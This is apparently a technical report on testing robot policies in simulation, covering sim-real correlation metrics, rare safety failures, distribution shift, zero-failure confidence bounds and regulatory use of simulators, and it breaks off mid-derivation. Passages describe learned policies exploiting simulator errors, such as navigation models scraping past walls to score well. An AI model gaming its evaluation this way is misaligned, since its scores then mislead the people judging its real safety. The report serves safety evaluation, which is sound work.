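# Validating robots in simulation: rare failures, distribution shift and attribution methods

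## How robots are tested before deployment

Robot validation means finding out, before a robot enters service, how well it does its tasks and how often it causes harm. This report covers embodied AI systems, which are machines such as mechanical arms, self-driving cars and drones in which learned software controls physical movement. Developers test them partly on hardware but largely in simulation, where crashes do no damage and a computer can run thousands of trials overnight. Developers usually judge a simulator by its sim-real correlation, or how closely scores in simulation track scores on real machines. This is a sensible standard for ranking systems, but a much weaker one for finding a failure that injures someone once in ten thousand runs, because such a rare failure hardly changes the score.

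### The closed loop

A policy is the learned system that turns a robot's observations, and sometimes an instruction, into actions. Each action changes the surroundings a little, the sensors pick up the change, and the policy acts again on the new readings. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop. A rollout is one complete run of a policy on a task, in simulation or on hardware.

A robot arm at a table might be told to move a coffee can onto a plate. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated safety tests, uses an arm with seven joints and a gripper. The policy takes in camera images and the instruction, and outputs a target position for each joint and a signal to open or close the gripper. The arm receives these commands 15 times a second for 50 to 90 seconds, so one rollout can involve more than a thousand commands. Many such policies are vision-language-action models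 (VLAs), which developers build by taking a large model pretrained on images and text and training it further to output motor commands.

A self-driving car runs the same loop on a road. It observes through cameras and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance), steers or brakes, and then observes how other drivers respond.

Robots are awkward to test because their actions affect what they sense next. An image classifier can be tested on a fixed set of photographs. But if a car brakes half a second earlier than the car that made a recording, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), concludes that most robotics problems need an interactive environment for this reason. In the survey's notation, the world has a state *s*, which includes the position of everything in it. The environment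 has to supply a transition model, which gives the next state after an action *a*, and an observation model, which gives the sensor readings *z* that a state produces. A simulator replaces both models with approximations.

### Three kinds of simulator

A physics engine calculates movement and contact from equations, using three-dimensional models of the robot and every object it might touch. A renderer then draws what the cameras would see. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated pipeline for building scenes. A language model proposes a layout, such as a messy counter, a solver places the objects, and the engine simulates gravity for 300 steps. If anything shifts by more than about two centimetres, the layout is revised. The main advantage of a physics engine is that it tracks the exact position of every object, so testers can log each contact and restart from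 the same scene as often as they like. However, its images have traditionally been poor, and somebody has to model each object. Yang and colleagues also argue that popular benchmarks train and test policies in nearly identical scenes, which makes high scores easy to get.

Scene reconstruction builds a simulated scene from recordings of a real place. In *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a user films a room for two to five minutes. Software then represents the room as small coloured disks and adjusts them until the rendered picture matches the video, a technique called Gaussian splatting. It extracts a solid surface from the disks and loads it into an ordinary physics engine. The process takes about half an hour on one graphics card. The scan improves the look and shape of the scene, but it does not measure how heavy or slippery a can is, and the engine still uses the usual approximations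 to calculate contact. Reconstruction also has trouble with places the camera never saw. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, notes that scenes rebuilt from a recorded drive break down visually when the simulated car strays too far from the original route.

A world model learns to predict what a robot would observe after given actions, instead of calculating it from equations. Testers use it as a simulator by feeding each prediction back to the policy. Waymo adapted Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, to generate matching camera and lidar data for its cars. Engineers can change a scene through driving inputs, road layout or a written prompt. The company's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way, almost none of which would appear in recorded driving. However, a world model's predictions are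 not guaranteed to obey physics, and Waymo's announcement includes demonstrations but no measurements of error. In manipulation, Jain and colleagues found that the video models openly available in 2025 did not reliably reproduce physical interactions.

### Failing the task and violating safety

A task failure is a rollout that does not reach its goal. The arm may miss the can, drop it, attempt an impossible movement or pick up the wrong object. A safety violation is a rollout that breaks a stated condition, such as a limit on contact force or a ban on knocking things over. Either can occur without the other, though people often confuse them. An arm that freezes at the start has failed its task but usually harmed nothing. Luo and colleagues show the reverse by leaning a white bottle against the coffee can. When the policy drags the can to the plate, the bottle falls, but a conventional checker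 records a success.

They ran four policies on 97 such tasks, each with a hazard and at least one safe way to finish. With a plain instruction, the rollouts divided as follows.

| | Safety condition held | Safety condition violated |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 9.8% | 23.9% |
| Task not completed | 20.5% | 45.8% |

About 71% of the successful rollouts were unsafe, so the success rate alone does not show whether a policy is safe. The violation rate alone is not much use either, because a policy can keep it low by rarely reaching the dangerous part of the task. Spelling out the hazard in the instruction did not help much. It cut completed tasks from 34% to 22% of rollouts, and 73% of the successes were still unsafe.

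These figures come from scenes designed to be hazardous, so they do not estimate how often a robot would do damage in an ordinary kitchen. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks of two standard benchmarks and added safety checks, including a 200-newton limit on contact force and a 5-millimetre limit on disturbing bystander objects. Over 18,000 simulated rollouts, 58% of task failures and 22% of successes violated at least one check. The exact percentages depend on the chosen thresholds, but the benchmarks' own scoring counted 3,324 rollouts with safety violations as successes, and a success rate cannot reveal such violations.

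Safety engineers define failure probability as the chance that a rollout violates a stated safety condition under a stated distribution of conditions. Changing either the safety condition or the distribution can change this probability, even if the robot stays the same.

### Rare failures in large numbers

The violations above are common. Luo and colleagues run each policy 30 times on each instruction, which is almost certain to reveal a flaw that appears in most rollouts. But if a harm occurs once in 10,000 rollouts, the chance of seeing it at least once in 30 independent rollouts is 1 − 0.9999³⁰, or about 0.3%.

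A harm that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 rollouts should not be left for later, because deployed robots can complete enough rollouts to make it frequent. The expected number of harms is the number of rollouts multiplied by the probability of harm in each, so a million rollouts would produce about 100. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) reports more than a million driverless rides a month from that spring. If we count each ride as a rollout, a 1-in-10,000 harm would occur about 100 times a month. How much this matters depends on the harm, since an operator could pay to repair 100 scuffed bumpers, but hitting 100 pedestrians would presumably end the service.

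### The conditions a robot meets

A deployed system's operating distribution is the mix of conditions it meets and how often each occurs. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, by the assurance company DNV, gives a simple driving example in which one car follows another and the conditions are their speeds and the distance between them. Most combinations are harmless, but near the edge of safe operation, where the gap is short for the speed, the cars collide if the leader brakes abruptly.

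That edge lies in the tail, the conditions that are individually rare in a distribution. Nearly all random tests in ordinary traffic fall outside it. Training data has a tail as well. If an arm learned from 10,000 demonstrations and only three involved a clear glass, clear glasses are in that tail, even if they are common in its owner's kitchen.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. For example, a robot arm trained under bright, even light might now work beside a window at dusk. Yang, Eppner and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, cite earlier findings that changes in lighting and camera position reduce success rates by 30–50%.

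A distribution shift can occur when familiar conditions simply become more or less frequent. Suppose an arm causes damage in 1 of 100,000 rollouts in normal light and 1 of 100 in strong glare. The overall failure probability is the average of the two, weighted by how often each condition occurs. If glare makes up 0.1% of the test conditions, the arm fails about twice in 100,000 rollouts. In a sunny room with glare 10% of the time, the same arm fails about 100 times in 100,000, a fiftyfold increase with no change to the policy.

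Developers often respond to rare failures by equipping the robot with an alarm that gives each rollout a warning score. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well these scores separate failures from successes. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if two failed rollouts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three successful ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the failure scores higher in five of the six possible failure-success pairs. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

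AUROC does not depend on how rare failures are, so a high score can be misleading. For example, an alarm might catch 90% of failures and go off in only 1% of successes. Over a million rollouts with 100 failures, it would give 90 correct warnings and about 10,000 false ones.

### Why physical trials run out

Testers could instead run the real robot until the rare case occurs. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how long this would take for cars. If a car has probability *R* of driving a mile without a failure, its chance of driving *n* miles in a row without one is *Rⁿ*. To show with confidence *C* that the car is at least that reliable, testers need n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) miles with no failures. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that a car matches that rate takes 275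 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

Fleets have grown a great deal since then. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. This is strong evidence about serious crashes, but the company still considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone. The total also combines many versions of the software, so there are fewer miles of evidence for each version. It includes no appreciable driving in snow, because these cities get hardly any, so a launch in a snowy winter elsewhere would be a distribution shift that the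 record doesn't cover. These miles were also driven after deployment, so they can confirm that a decision to launch was sound, but they weren't available when it was made.

Robot arms have no comparable fleet to draw on. *X2Real* (2026), a simulation benchmark, notes that real trials capture sensor noise, control delays and true contact, but that the supply of robots and test sites limits their number. One of the larger efforts, *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), gathered over 700 real trials for each of three tasks. If 700 trials of a task had all gone without a violation, the same formula would rule out only failure rates above roughly 1 in 230. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a violation. At two minutes each, one robot would need 1,000 hours to test one version of the policy on one task. Staging dangerous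 situations would be quicker, but it would be unethical to send children running in front of a car to see whether it stops. Using dummies on a test track avoids that problem, but it shows only how the car handles the chosen scene, not how often such scenes occur.

### An estimate of the world

Most testing therefore has to happen in simulation, but simulators only approximate the world, and Aljalbout and colleagues list many of their errors. Simulators treat robot limbs as perfectly rigid when real ones bend, and they rarely model the drop in a battery's voltage under load, which weakens the motors. Simulated people follow simple scripts. Contact is especially hard to simulate because real materials deform and alternate between sticking and slipping, while most engines use simplified contact points and friction rules to save time. A policy trained in such a simulator may even learn to exploit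 these errors, scoring well with movements that would fail on hardware.

The survey distinguishes the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference between a policy's average scores in the two. The performance gap can be small even when the reality gap is large, provided the policy tolerates the discrepancies. This helps developers, since no simulator will ever be exact, but it also means that matching averages do not show that a simulator is right in detail.

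A simulator's details can matter most where safety is at stake. In the tabletop half of the tests by Fan and colleagues, a typical violation of the force limit lasted a single control step. Their physics engine calculates contact once per step, which smooths out brief impacts, and they warn that the recorded forces are partly products of the engine. The readings can therefore only approximate how hard the simulated arm would have hit a real table. In a small trial on a real arm, 4 of the 26 completed tasks were done unsafely, so the problem is not confined to the simulator.

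## Measuring agreement between simulation and reality

No simulator is exact, so developers need to know whether its results are still useful. They usually check this by paired evaluation, running the same policies in simulation and on hardware and comparing the scores.

### Paired evaluation

Testers first choose several policies, ideally some good and some bad. They build a simulated copy of the real test scene, with the same robot, camera positions and objects, and settle on one rule for scoring a rollout. They then run every policy many times in both scenes, which gives each policy a real score and a simulated score.

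In *SimFoundry*, a system that builds simulated scenes from video, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) divide the area where each object may start into 25 squares and run 25 rollouts per policy, using each square once. They match the range of starting positions in simulation and reality but deliberately do not copy every position exactly, because they want scores to agree across the whole range, not just at a few lucky positions.

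### Three measures of agreement

Suppose policy *i* succeeds in a fraction *xᵢ* of its real rollouts and *yᵢ* of its simulated ones. Here are invented scores for five policies.

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Real rank | Simulated rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 70% | 45% | 2 | 2 |
| C | 60% | 30% | 3 | 4 |
| D | 55% | 35% | 4 | 3 |
| E | 20% | 5% | 5 | 5 |

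The Pearson correlation, *r*, measures how close the points lie to a straight line when testers plot one set of scores against the other. If x̄ and ȳ are the average real and simulated scores, then

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

The correlation coefficient r runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means the points lie exactly on an upward-sloping line. The averages in the table are 59% and 35%. With values in percentage points, the numerator is 2,050 and the two sums in the denominator are 2,620 and 1,650, so r = 2,050 / √(2,620 × 1,650), or about 0.99.

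Spearman's rank correlation, *ρ*, uses only the order of the policies. If *dᵢ* is the difference between policy *i*'s two ranks and there are *n* policies without ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

Only C and D change places, so Σdᵢ² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, saw problems with both. Pearson's *r* penalises a simulator that gets the order right along a curve instead of a line, and it swings wildly when all the policies are about equally good. Spearman's *ρ* treats every swap alike, even one between policies whose real scores differ only by noise. They proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which weights each mistake by how much it matters on the real robot:

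MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j)

Here V(i, j) is the real gap |xᵢ − xⱼ| if simulation puts the two policies in the wrong order, and zero otherwise. MMRV runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. C and D are 5 points apart in reality, so each has a worst violation of 0.05 and the other policies have none. The MMRV is (0.05 + 0.05)/5 = 0.02.

If simulation had given C 35%, D 5% and E 30%, D and E would have swapped ranks instead. Spearman's *ρ* would still be 0.9. But D is 35 points better than E in reality, so the MMRV would rise to 0.14, and *r* would fall to 0.58.

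None of the three measures depends on the overall level of the scores. The simulated success rates in the table are on average 24 points too low, and halving them all would not change any of the measures. In their 2025 paper on sim-to-real transfer, Yang and colleagues therefore suggest that testers also report the squared difference between the simulated and real success rates, and how far the robot's movements diverge between simulation and reality.

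### From navigation robots to robot arms

An early paired evaluation showed that success in a popular simulator could be a poor predictor of success on a real robot. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) scanned a laboratory room with cardboard obstacles and tested nine navigation models in the scan and on a small wheeled robot. Each model drove five routes in three layouts, three times each, for 810 runs across simulation and reality. Under the settings of a 2019 public competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. All but one of the models succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely.

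Much of the mismatch came from collisions. When the simulated robot hit a wall, it slid along it like a video game character, and the models had learned to take shortcuts by scraping past obstacles. The real robot stopped on contact. With sliding switched off and no artificial noise in the robot's movements, the correlation rose to 0.844. Kadian and colleagues chose these settings from 22 combinations because they gave the highest correlation on the same nine models, so the figure is probably slightly too high. But removing the sliding clearly made the simulation more physically accurate.

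*What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reports an even larger change in correlation. It compares image-processing networks that robot policies can build on. Scores on CortexBench, an existing collection of simulated tasks, had a correlation of −0.475 with real performance, so the networks that did better in simulation tended to do worse on robots. The correlation was 0.895 for simulated tasks designed to match the real ones.

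Li and colleagues brought paired evaluation to robot arms with SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of common laboratory set-ups. They concentrated on errors in control and appearance rather than trying to make perfect copies. To reduce control errors, they replayed recorded commands in simulation and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the joints until the simulated arm followed the recorded path. Before this adjustment, a simulated arm replaying a successful demonstration missed the drink can. To reduce errors in appearance, they placed a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm.

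Li and colleagues ran over 1,500 paired evaluations on two robots and eight task families. For six policies on one of the robots, the average *r* was 0.924 and the average MMRV was 0.056. A common shortcut, measuring how well each policy predicts the actions in recorded demonstrations, had an *r* of only 0.308. But three of the six policies were the same model at the beginning of training, 15% of the way through and at the end. A policy that has barely begun training will fail in almost any setting, simulated or real, so including one makes a high correlation easier to get.

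I find a smaller test more persuasive, because the prediction came first.

In simulation, slightly wrong colours on the robot's arm made the Octo-Base policy fail completely but affected the RT-1-X policy less. Li and colleagues then covered the real arm in gift wrap, and Octo-Base's performance again dropped more.

### Scenes built from video

SIMPLER's pasted backgrounds do not work for a moving camera, such as the wrist camera that most recent policies use. PolaRiS avoids this problem by reconstructing the whole room in three dimensions. Jain and colleagues tested five policies in six scenes, with 20 real rollouts for each combination (600 in all) and over 93,000 simulated ones. They gave partial credit for reaching and lifting an object. The average *r* between simulated and real scores was 0.83. On LIBERO, an older simulated benchmark, nearly all the same policies scored between 90%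 and 95%, although their real scores ranged from poor to good.

PolaRiS needs an extra step to work this well. Before testing a policy in simulation, Jain and colleagues train it briefly on a mixture of 90% original data and 10% simulated demonstrations from scenes not used in the test. This adapts the policy to small visual differences such as missing shadows. Without this training, the correlation was too low to rank the policies reliably, but too much of it also lowered the correlation. The policy in the simulator is therefore a slightly altered version of the one on the robot. That is acceptable for choosing between designs but awkward for safety testing, because the extra training might remove the mistake testers are looking for.

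Ranawaka and colleagues omit this step. Across seven tasks, SimFoundry had a mean *r* of 0.911 and a mean MMRV of 0.018. Three of the tasks show how much these averages can hide.

| Task | Real success of each policy | Simulated success | *r* | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a marker in a cup | 40, 92, 28, 88, 88% | 40, 88, 28, 88, 80% | 0.995 | 0.008 |
| Stack dishes | 100, 100, 40% | 34, 64, 0% | 0.883 | 0.000 |
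| Throw away trash | 20, 48, 0% | 0, 4, 0% | 0.910 | 0.067 |

The marker scores agree almost exactly. In the trash task, the best policy succeeded in nearly half its real rollouts and almost never in simulation, yet *r* is still above 0.9.

Ranawaka and colleagues also ran their policies in PolaRiS, where the mean *r* was more than 0.59 lower. They skipped the extra training that Jain and colleagues recommend, so this result shows that PolaRiS depends on that training, but it doesn't show that PolaRiS is worse when people use it as intended.

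A stricter approach is to compare individual rollouts. *SceneRig* (2026), which reconstructs a scene from a single image, copies the starting conditions of each real rollout and checks whether the simulated one has the same outcome. Raw agreement can be misleading. If a policy succeeds 80% of the time in both domains and the outcomes are unrelated, they will match in 68% of cases. *SceneRig* therefore also uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. *SceneRig*'s MMRV over ten combinations of policy and task was 0.04, compared with 0.11 for SimFoundry.

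### Three simulators compared

Most of these results come from people testing their own simulators. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (June 2026) is more useful for comparison because it tests the same five VLAs (π0, π0-FAST, π0.5, GR00T N1.6 and GR00T N1.7) on three existing benchmarks, VLA-Arena, SIMPLER and REALM. The study matched nine tabletop tasks between simulation and a real arm, and varied the look of the scene, the layout, the wording of the instruction, and the object, which could be one the policy had not seen before. It included 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real rollouts.

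The table gives Spearman's *ρ* for each kind of change, followed by the averages.

| Simulator | Look | Layout | Wording | New object | Average *ρ* | Average *r* | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | – | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.128 |
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.785 | 0.030 |

SIMPLER has no test with new objects and lacked two of the nine tasks, so its average is not strictly comparable. But its *r* of 0.402 is far below the 0.924 that Li and colleagues obtained with older policies. A correlation is specific to a simulator and a particular set of policies and tasks, so it may not hold for the next generation of policies.

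The best simulator also depends on the decision it is used for. REALM has the highest average, but a developer who only wanted to pick the best policy would have done equally well with VLA-Arena. π0.5 ranked first in both simulators under all four kinds of change, and it ranked first on the real robot under three of them.

The researchers then tested whether the same changes do the most damage in both domains. For each policy, they took its success rate *S* under one kind of change and calculated

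I = (S_max − S) / (S_max − S_min)

where S_max and S_min are its highest and lowest success rates across the different kinds of change. The most harmful change scores 1 and the least harmful scores 0. If a policy succeeds 80%, 60%, 70% and 40% of the time under the four changes, its scores are 0, 0.5, 0.25 and 1. These are the averages over the policies:

| | Look | Layout | Wording | New object |
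|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | – |

Only REALM ranks the changes in the same order as the real robot. A developer relying on VLA-Arena would have worked on layout first, although unfamiliar objects were the bigger weakness. However, REALM's match is partly due to the researchers' modified layout test, since the original left the target object in place and altered only its surroundings. The formula also doesn't show how much damage a change does, because the worst change scores 1 whether it lowers a policy's performance by five points or fifty.

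Light fine-tuning on demonstrations recorded in REALM raised the average *ρ* from 0.700 to 0.875 and halved the MMRV to 0.015. The average error in the damage scores fell from 0.110 to 0.041. Some policies became worse at tasks such as stacking a cube, but their simulated results resembled the real ones more closely. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the damage scores matched reality less well than with no fine-tuning, probably because the policies had begun to memorise the simulated tasks and responded less to changes such as a reworded instruction.

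### How much five policies can show

Five is a very small number for a correlation. If we treat the policies as a random sample from a larger population, a standard approximation by the statistician Ronald Fisher gives a 95% confidence interval of

tanh[artanh(r) ± 1.96/√(n − 3)]

For five policies and an *r* of 0.9, the 95% confidence interval from the Fisher transformation is about 0.09 to 0.99. With 20 policies, it would be 0.76 to 0.96. Three of SimFoundry's seven tasks have only three policies, so the interval can't be calculated because the standard error formula divides by zero.

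Rank correlations are just as fragile. Five policies can be ranked in 120 ways, and 14 of these give a *ρ* of at least 0.7 against any fixed order. A simulator that ranked policies at random would therefore do at least as well as REALM's average on about 12% of single comparisons. Averaging over several kinds of change helps, but less than it seems, because the same five policies appear each time and some are closely related.

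The real scores are uncertain too. In the June comparison, five real rollouts on each of nine tasks gave 45 per policy for each kind of change. If a policy's true success rate is 50%, the standard error on 45 rollouts is about 7.5 percentage points, so two policies whose true rates differ by 10 points could easily be ranked in the wrong order. Jain and colleagues estimate this noise by bootstrapping, which means they redraw the rollouts at random 500 times, allowing repeats, and recalculate the correlation each time. This is good practice, but it does not cover the uncertainty from the choice of these five policies.

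REALM's lead over VLA-Arena, 0.700 to 0.575, is therefore weak evidence that REALM is the better simulator. The researchers warn against reading their results as a definitive ranking.

### The case for ranking in simulation

Despite these doubts, simulation is very good for everyday development, where the usual task is choosing which of several versions to keep. Kadian and colleagues needed 40.5 hours of robot time for results that their simulator produced in under a minute. At two minutes each, the 93,000 rollouts in the PolaRiS study would have taken one real robot about 3,100 hours. Building a new PolaRiS scene typically takes less than 20 minutes of human work.

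Simulated tests are also easy to repeat. Testers can start every policy from exactly the same conditions, whereas real robots wear out and somebody has to put the objects back by hand. Testers can also start halfway through a task. Ranawaka and colleagues did this with a task that involves putting a marker in a drawer, and found that π0.5 nearly always finished once the drawer was open. From this result, a developer would know to collect more data on opening drawers.

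Ranking also tolerates a lot of error if it affects all the policies similarly. When Jain and colleagues randomly varied friction and mass by up to 20% and the controller settings by up to 10%, every policy did worse, but *r* stayed at 0.76 or above. A developer can therefore discard weak versions in simulation and test only the promising ones on the robot. Jain and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, recommend simulation for this purpose, alongside real tests.

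### Simulation as evidence for regulators

A regulator deciding whether to approve a car usually has one system to judge, so a ranking is of little use. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which remains in force with a consolidated version dated 24 March 2026, covers the approval of fully automated vehicles that operate in a set area, on a fixed route or in a car park. It defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. Showing that a car meets this standard requires an estimate of its risk, which a simulator can get wrong for every car even if it ranks them correctly.

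Manufacturers may submit simulated results, but the regulation has a separate part on credibility assessment, which means showing that a simulator is good enough for how they use it. The European Commission sets out the components of this assessment and the documents that manufacturers must supply. *Digital Twin Qualification*, a page by Validas, a company in this business, lists steps that include code verification and calculation verification. Broadly, code verification checks that the program does what its designers intended, and calculation verification checks its numerical accuracy. Validation is the further step of comparing the simulator's results with the real world.

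A UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, which help a human driver who remains responsible for the car, also sets principles for assessing simulators. For fully automated driving, UNECE's *ADS* (2024), a proposal submitted to the UN's vehicle regulation body that July, contains draft provisions on such assessments. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), which governs vehicle approval more generally, requires manufacturers to report any change to a simulation model or its software that is likely to invalidate the earlier validation. The authority may then require a new validation.

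Euro NCAP (2025), a consumer programme that rates the safety of new cars, has the manufacturer compare its simulation with its own physical tests, then use the simulation to predict the car's results across a grid of test cases. Euro NCAP picks some of those cases at random, obtains the simulated data for them and repeats them with a real car. Because the manufacturer doesn't know which cases will be picked, it can't tune the simulator to fit only those. However, the check covers only the situations in the grid, so a dangerous situation that nobody thought to include would go untested both in simulation and with the real car.

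## Why high agreement can hide rare failures

A simulator can rank policies in exactly the right order and still be no help in estimating a harm that occurs once in 100,000 rollouts. There are four reasons for this, and fixing one leaves the other three in place. Correlation doesn't measure the absolute level of risk, common outcomes dominate any overall score, testers run too few trials, and the simulator's own errors are usually far larger than the risk being estimated.

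### Correlation ignores the level of risk

Halving every simulated score leaves the correlation unchanged, even when it changes which policies count as safe. Suppose five policies violate a safety condition in 2, 4, 6, 8 and 12 of every 10,000 real rollouts, and a simulator gives half of each rate: 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Pearson's *r* is 1, because multiplying every rate by the same positive constant scales its numerator and denominator equally. The rank correlation is also 1, and the MMRV is 0. But if the acceptable limit is 5 in 10,000, only two of the policies meet it in reality, while four meet it in simulation. If the simulator divided every rate by 100 instead, all three metrics would be the same and all five policies would pass.

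*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) ran five policies on 45 table layouts, once each in simulation and once each on a cheap 3D-printed arm. The policies ranked in the same order in both, but every policy did better in simulation, by between 9 and 31 percentage points. The best one succeeded in 84% of simulated rollouts and 64% of real ones, so its real failure rate was more than double its simulated one. The gap arose partly because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated bin, so the arm kept knocking it out of place.

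Hickok recommends treating simulated success rates as upper bounds. This is reasonable for Hickok's set-up but not as a general rule, because simulated success was far lower than real success in SimFoundry's trash-throwing task.

Even if a simulator were always wrong by the same factor, correcting its estimate of a rare failure's rate would be difficult. To measure the factor, testers would have to see the failure on real robots often enough to estimate its rate, and by then they would hardly need the simulator. A factor measured on a common failure, such as dropping cups, might not apply to a rare one, such as crushing fingers.

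### Common outcomes dominate the score

Suppose policies A to E fail in 10%, 30%, 40%, 45% and 80% of rollouts under ordinary conditions, and a simulator reproduces these rates exactly. The simulator leaves out only one condition, a child reaching across the table, which happens in 1 of every 10,000 real rollouts. When it does, policy A always hits the child's hand, while the other four always stop safely and finish the task.

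Policy A's real failure rate is

0.9999 × 10% + 0.0001 × 100% = 10.009%

The other four rates shrink slightly. Policy B's, for example, falls from 30% to 29.997%. The correlation between the simulated and real failure rates is about 0.99999999, the rank correlation is 1, and the MMRV is 0. Policy A ranks best of the five, though it is the only one that hurts people.

This calculation assumes that testers know the real rates exactly. With a realistic number of trials, they probably wouldn't encounter the child. A 1-in-10,000 condition has about a 6% chance of appearing at least once in 600 real rollouts, the size of the PolaRiS comparison. Correlating only the injury rates doesn't help either. If no policy injures anyone during the tests, all the measured real rates are zero, so the denominator of *r* is zero and the correlation is undefined.

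A robot with a higher success score can even be less safe. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tested simulated robots that follow spoken-style directions through buildings, and found that the agent with the highest success rate also had the largest share of successes involving a collision.

One remedy is to score each hazard separately and to count failures per opportunity instead of per rollout. In *SafeManip* (2026), a set of safety checks for simulated household tasks, a rollout on one group of tasks triggered the collision checks 8 to 19 times but the checks on releasing an object only about twice. Suppose each opportunity for a collision carries a 1% risk of a violation, each release carries a 5% risk, and the opportunities are independent. Then 15 collision opportunities give a 14% chance of at least one violation per rollout, and two releases give just under 10%. Collisions look like the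 bigger problem, although each release is five times as likely to go wrong. A robot that released objects constantly would commit many more violations than the overall score suggested. But separate scores can only cover hazards that somebody thought to include, so they wouldn't have helped in the example of the child.

### Zero failures in *n* trials

Testers often report that a robot completed all its trials without an accident. How reassuring this is depends on the number of trials. Kalra and Paddock's formula for failure-free miles applies to independent trials too. Solved for the failure probability *q*, it gives a 95% upper bound after *n* trials without a failure:

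q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Drug-safety specialists call the approximation the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

Supporting a claimed failure rate of 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. At two minutes per trial, one robot would have to run day and night for more than a year (10,000 hours). *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reports no collisions in 18 real rollouts of a robot with a "shield" that overrides dangerous commands. With the shield switched off, the robot collided in 28% of rollouts, which is decent evidence that the shield helps. But with only 18 rollouts, the exact 95% upper bound on the shielded robot's collision rate is about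 15%, or roughly one collision in every seven rollouts.

*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) gives an upper bound on the failure rate for any number of observed failures. If testers see *k* failures in *n* rollouts, the bound is the largest failure rate *q* for which the chance of seeing *k* or fewer failures is still at least 5%. With *k* = 0, this gives the rule of three. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to support a bound of 1 in 100,000 from 300,000 to about 474,000.

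Choosing the best of several policies also raises the number of trials needed. Suppose a developer tests 20 policies, calculates a 95% bound for each and deploys the one with the lowest. That policy's bound may be lowest by luck. In the worst case, where all 20 policies are equally good, the chance that its bound is correct falls to 0.95²⁰, or 36%. To restore 95% confidence, each separate bound needs a confidence of 0.95^(1/20), or about 99.7%, which requires roughly 600,000 trials per policy without a failure. Vincent and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 20 plans for turning an egg-shaped object in a simulated robot hand. Their uncorrected bounds were wrong more often than the stated confidence level allowed, and the correction fixed this. Because simulators are best at ranking policies, this correction should be routine.

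The rule of three also assumes that testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for such events. If a checker catches only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. If it records only whether the can reached the plate, it gives no bound on how often bottles break.

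The 3/n figure is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A well-built robot's true failure rate may be far lower, and engineers often have good reasons to think so, such as a motor too weak to hurt anyone. But the evidence for the lower rate then comes from those reasons, and the clean test record adds very little.

### The simulator's own error

The obvious way to get 300,000 trials is to run them in simulation, where that many are practical. They would show that the policy rarely fails in the simulator. Concluding that it also rarely fails on the real robot requires an assumption about how much the simulator and reality can differ.

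Vincent and colleagues state that assumption as a single number, α. Let *q_sim* be the failure probability in simulation and *q_real* the failure probability in reality, and suppose that

q_real ≤ q_sim + α

If *n* simulated rollouts produce no failures, then with 95% confidence *q_sim* is at most about 3/n. Adding α to both sides gives a bound on the real robot:

q_real ≤ 3/n + α

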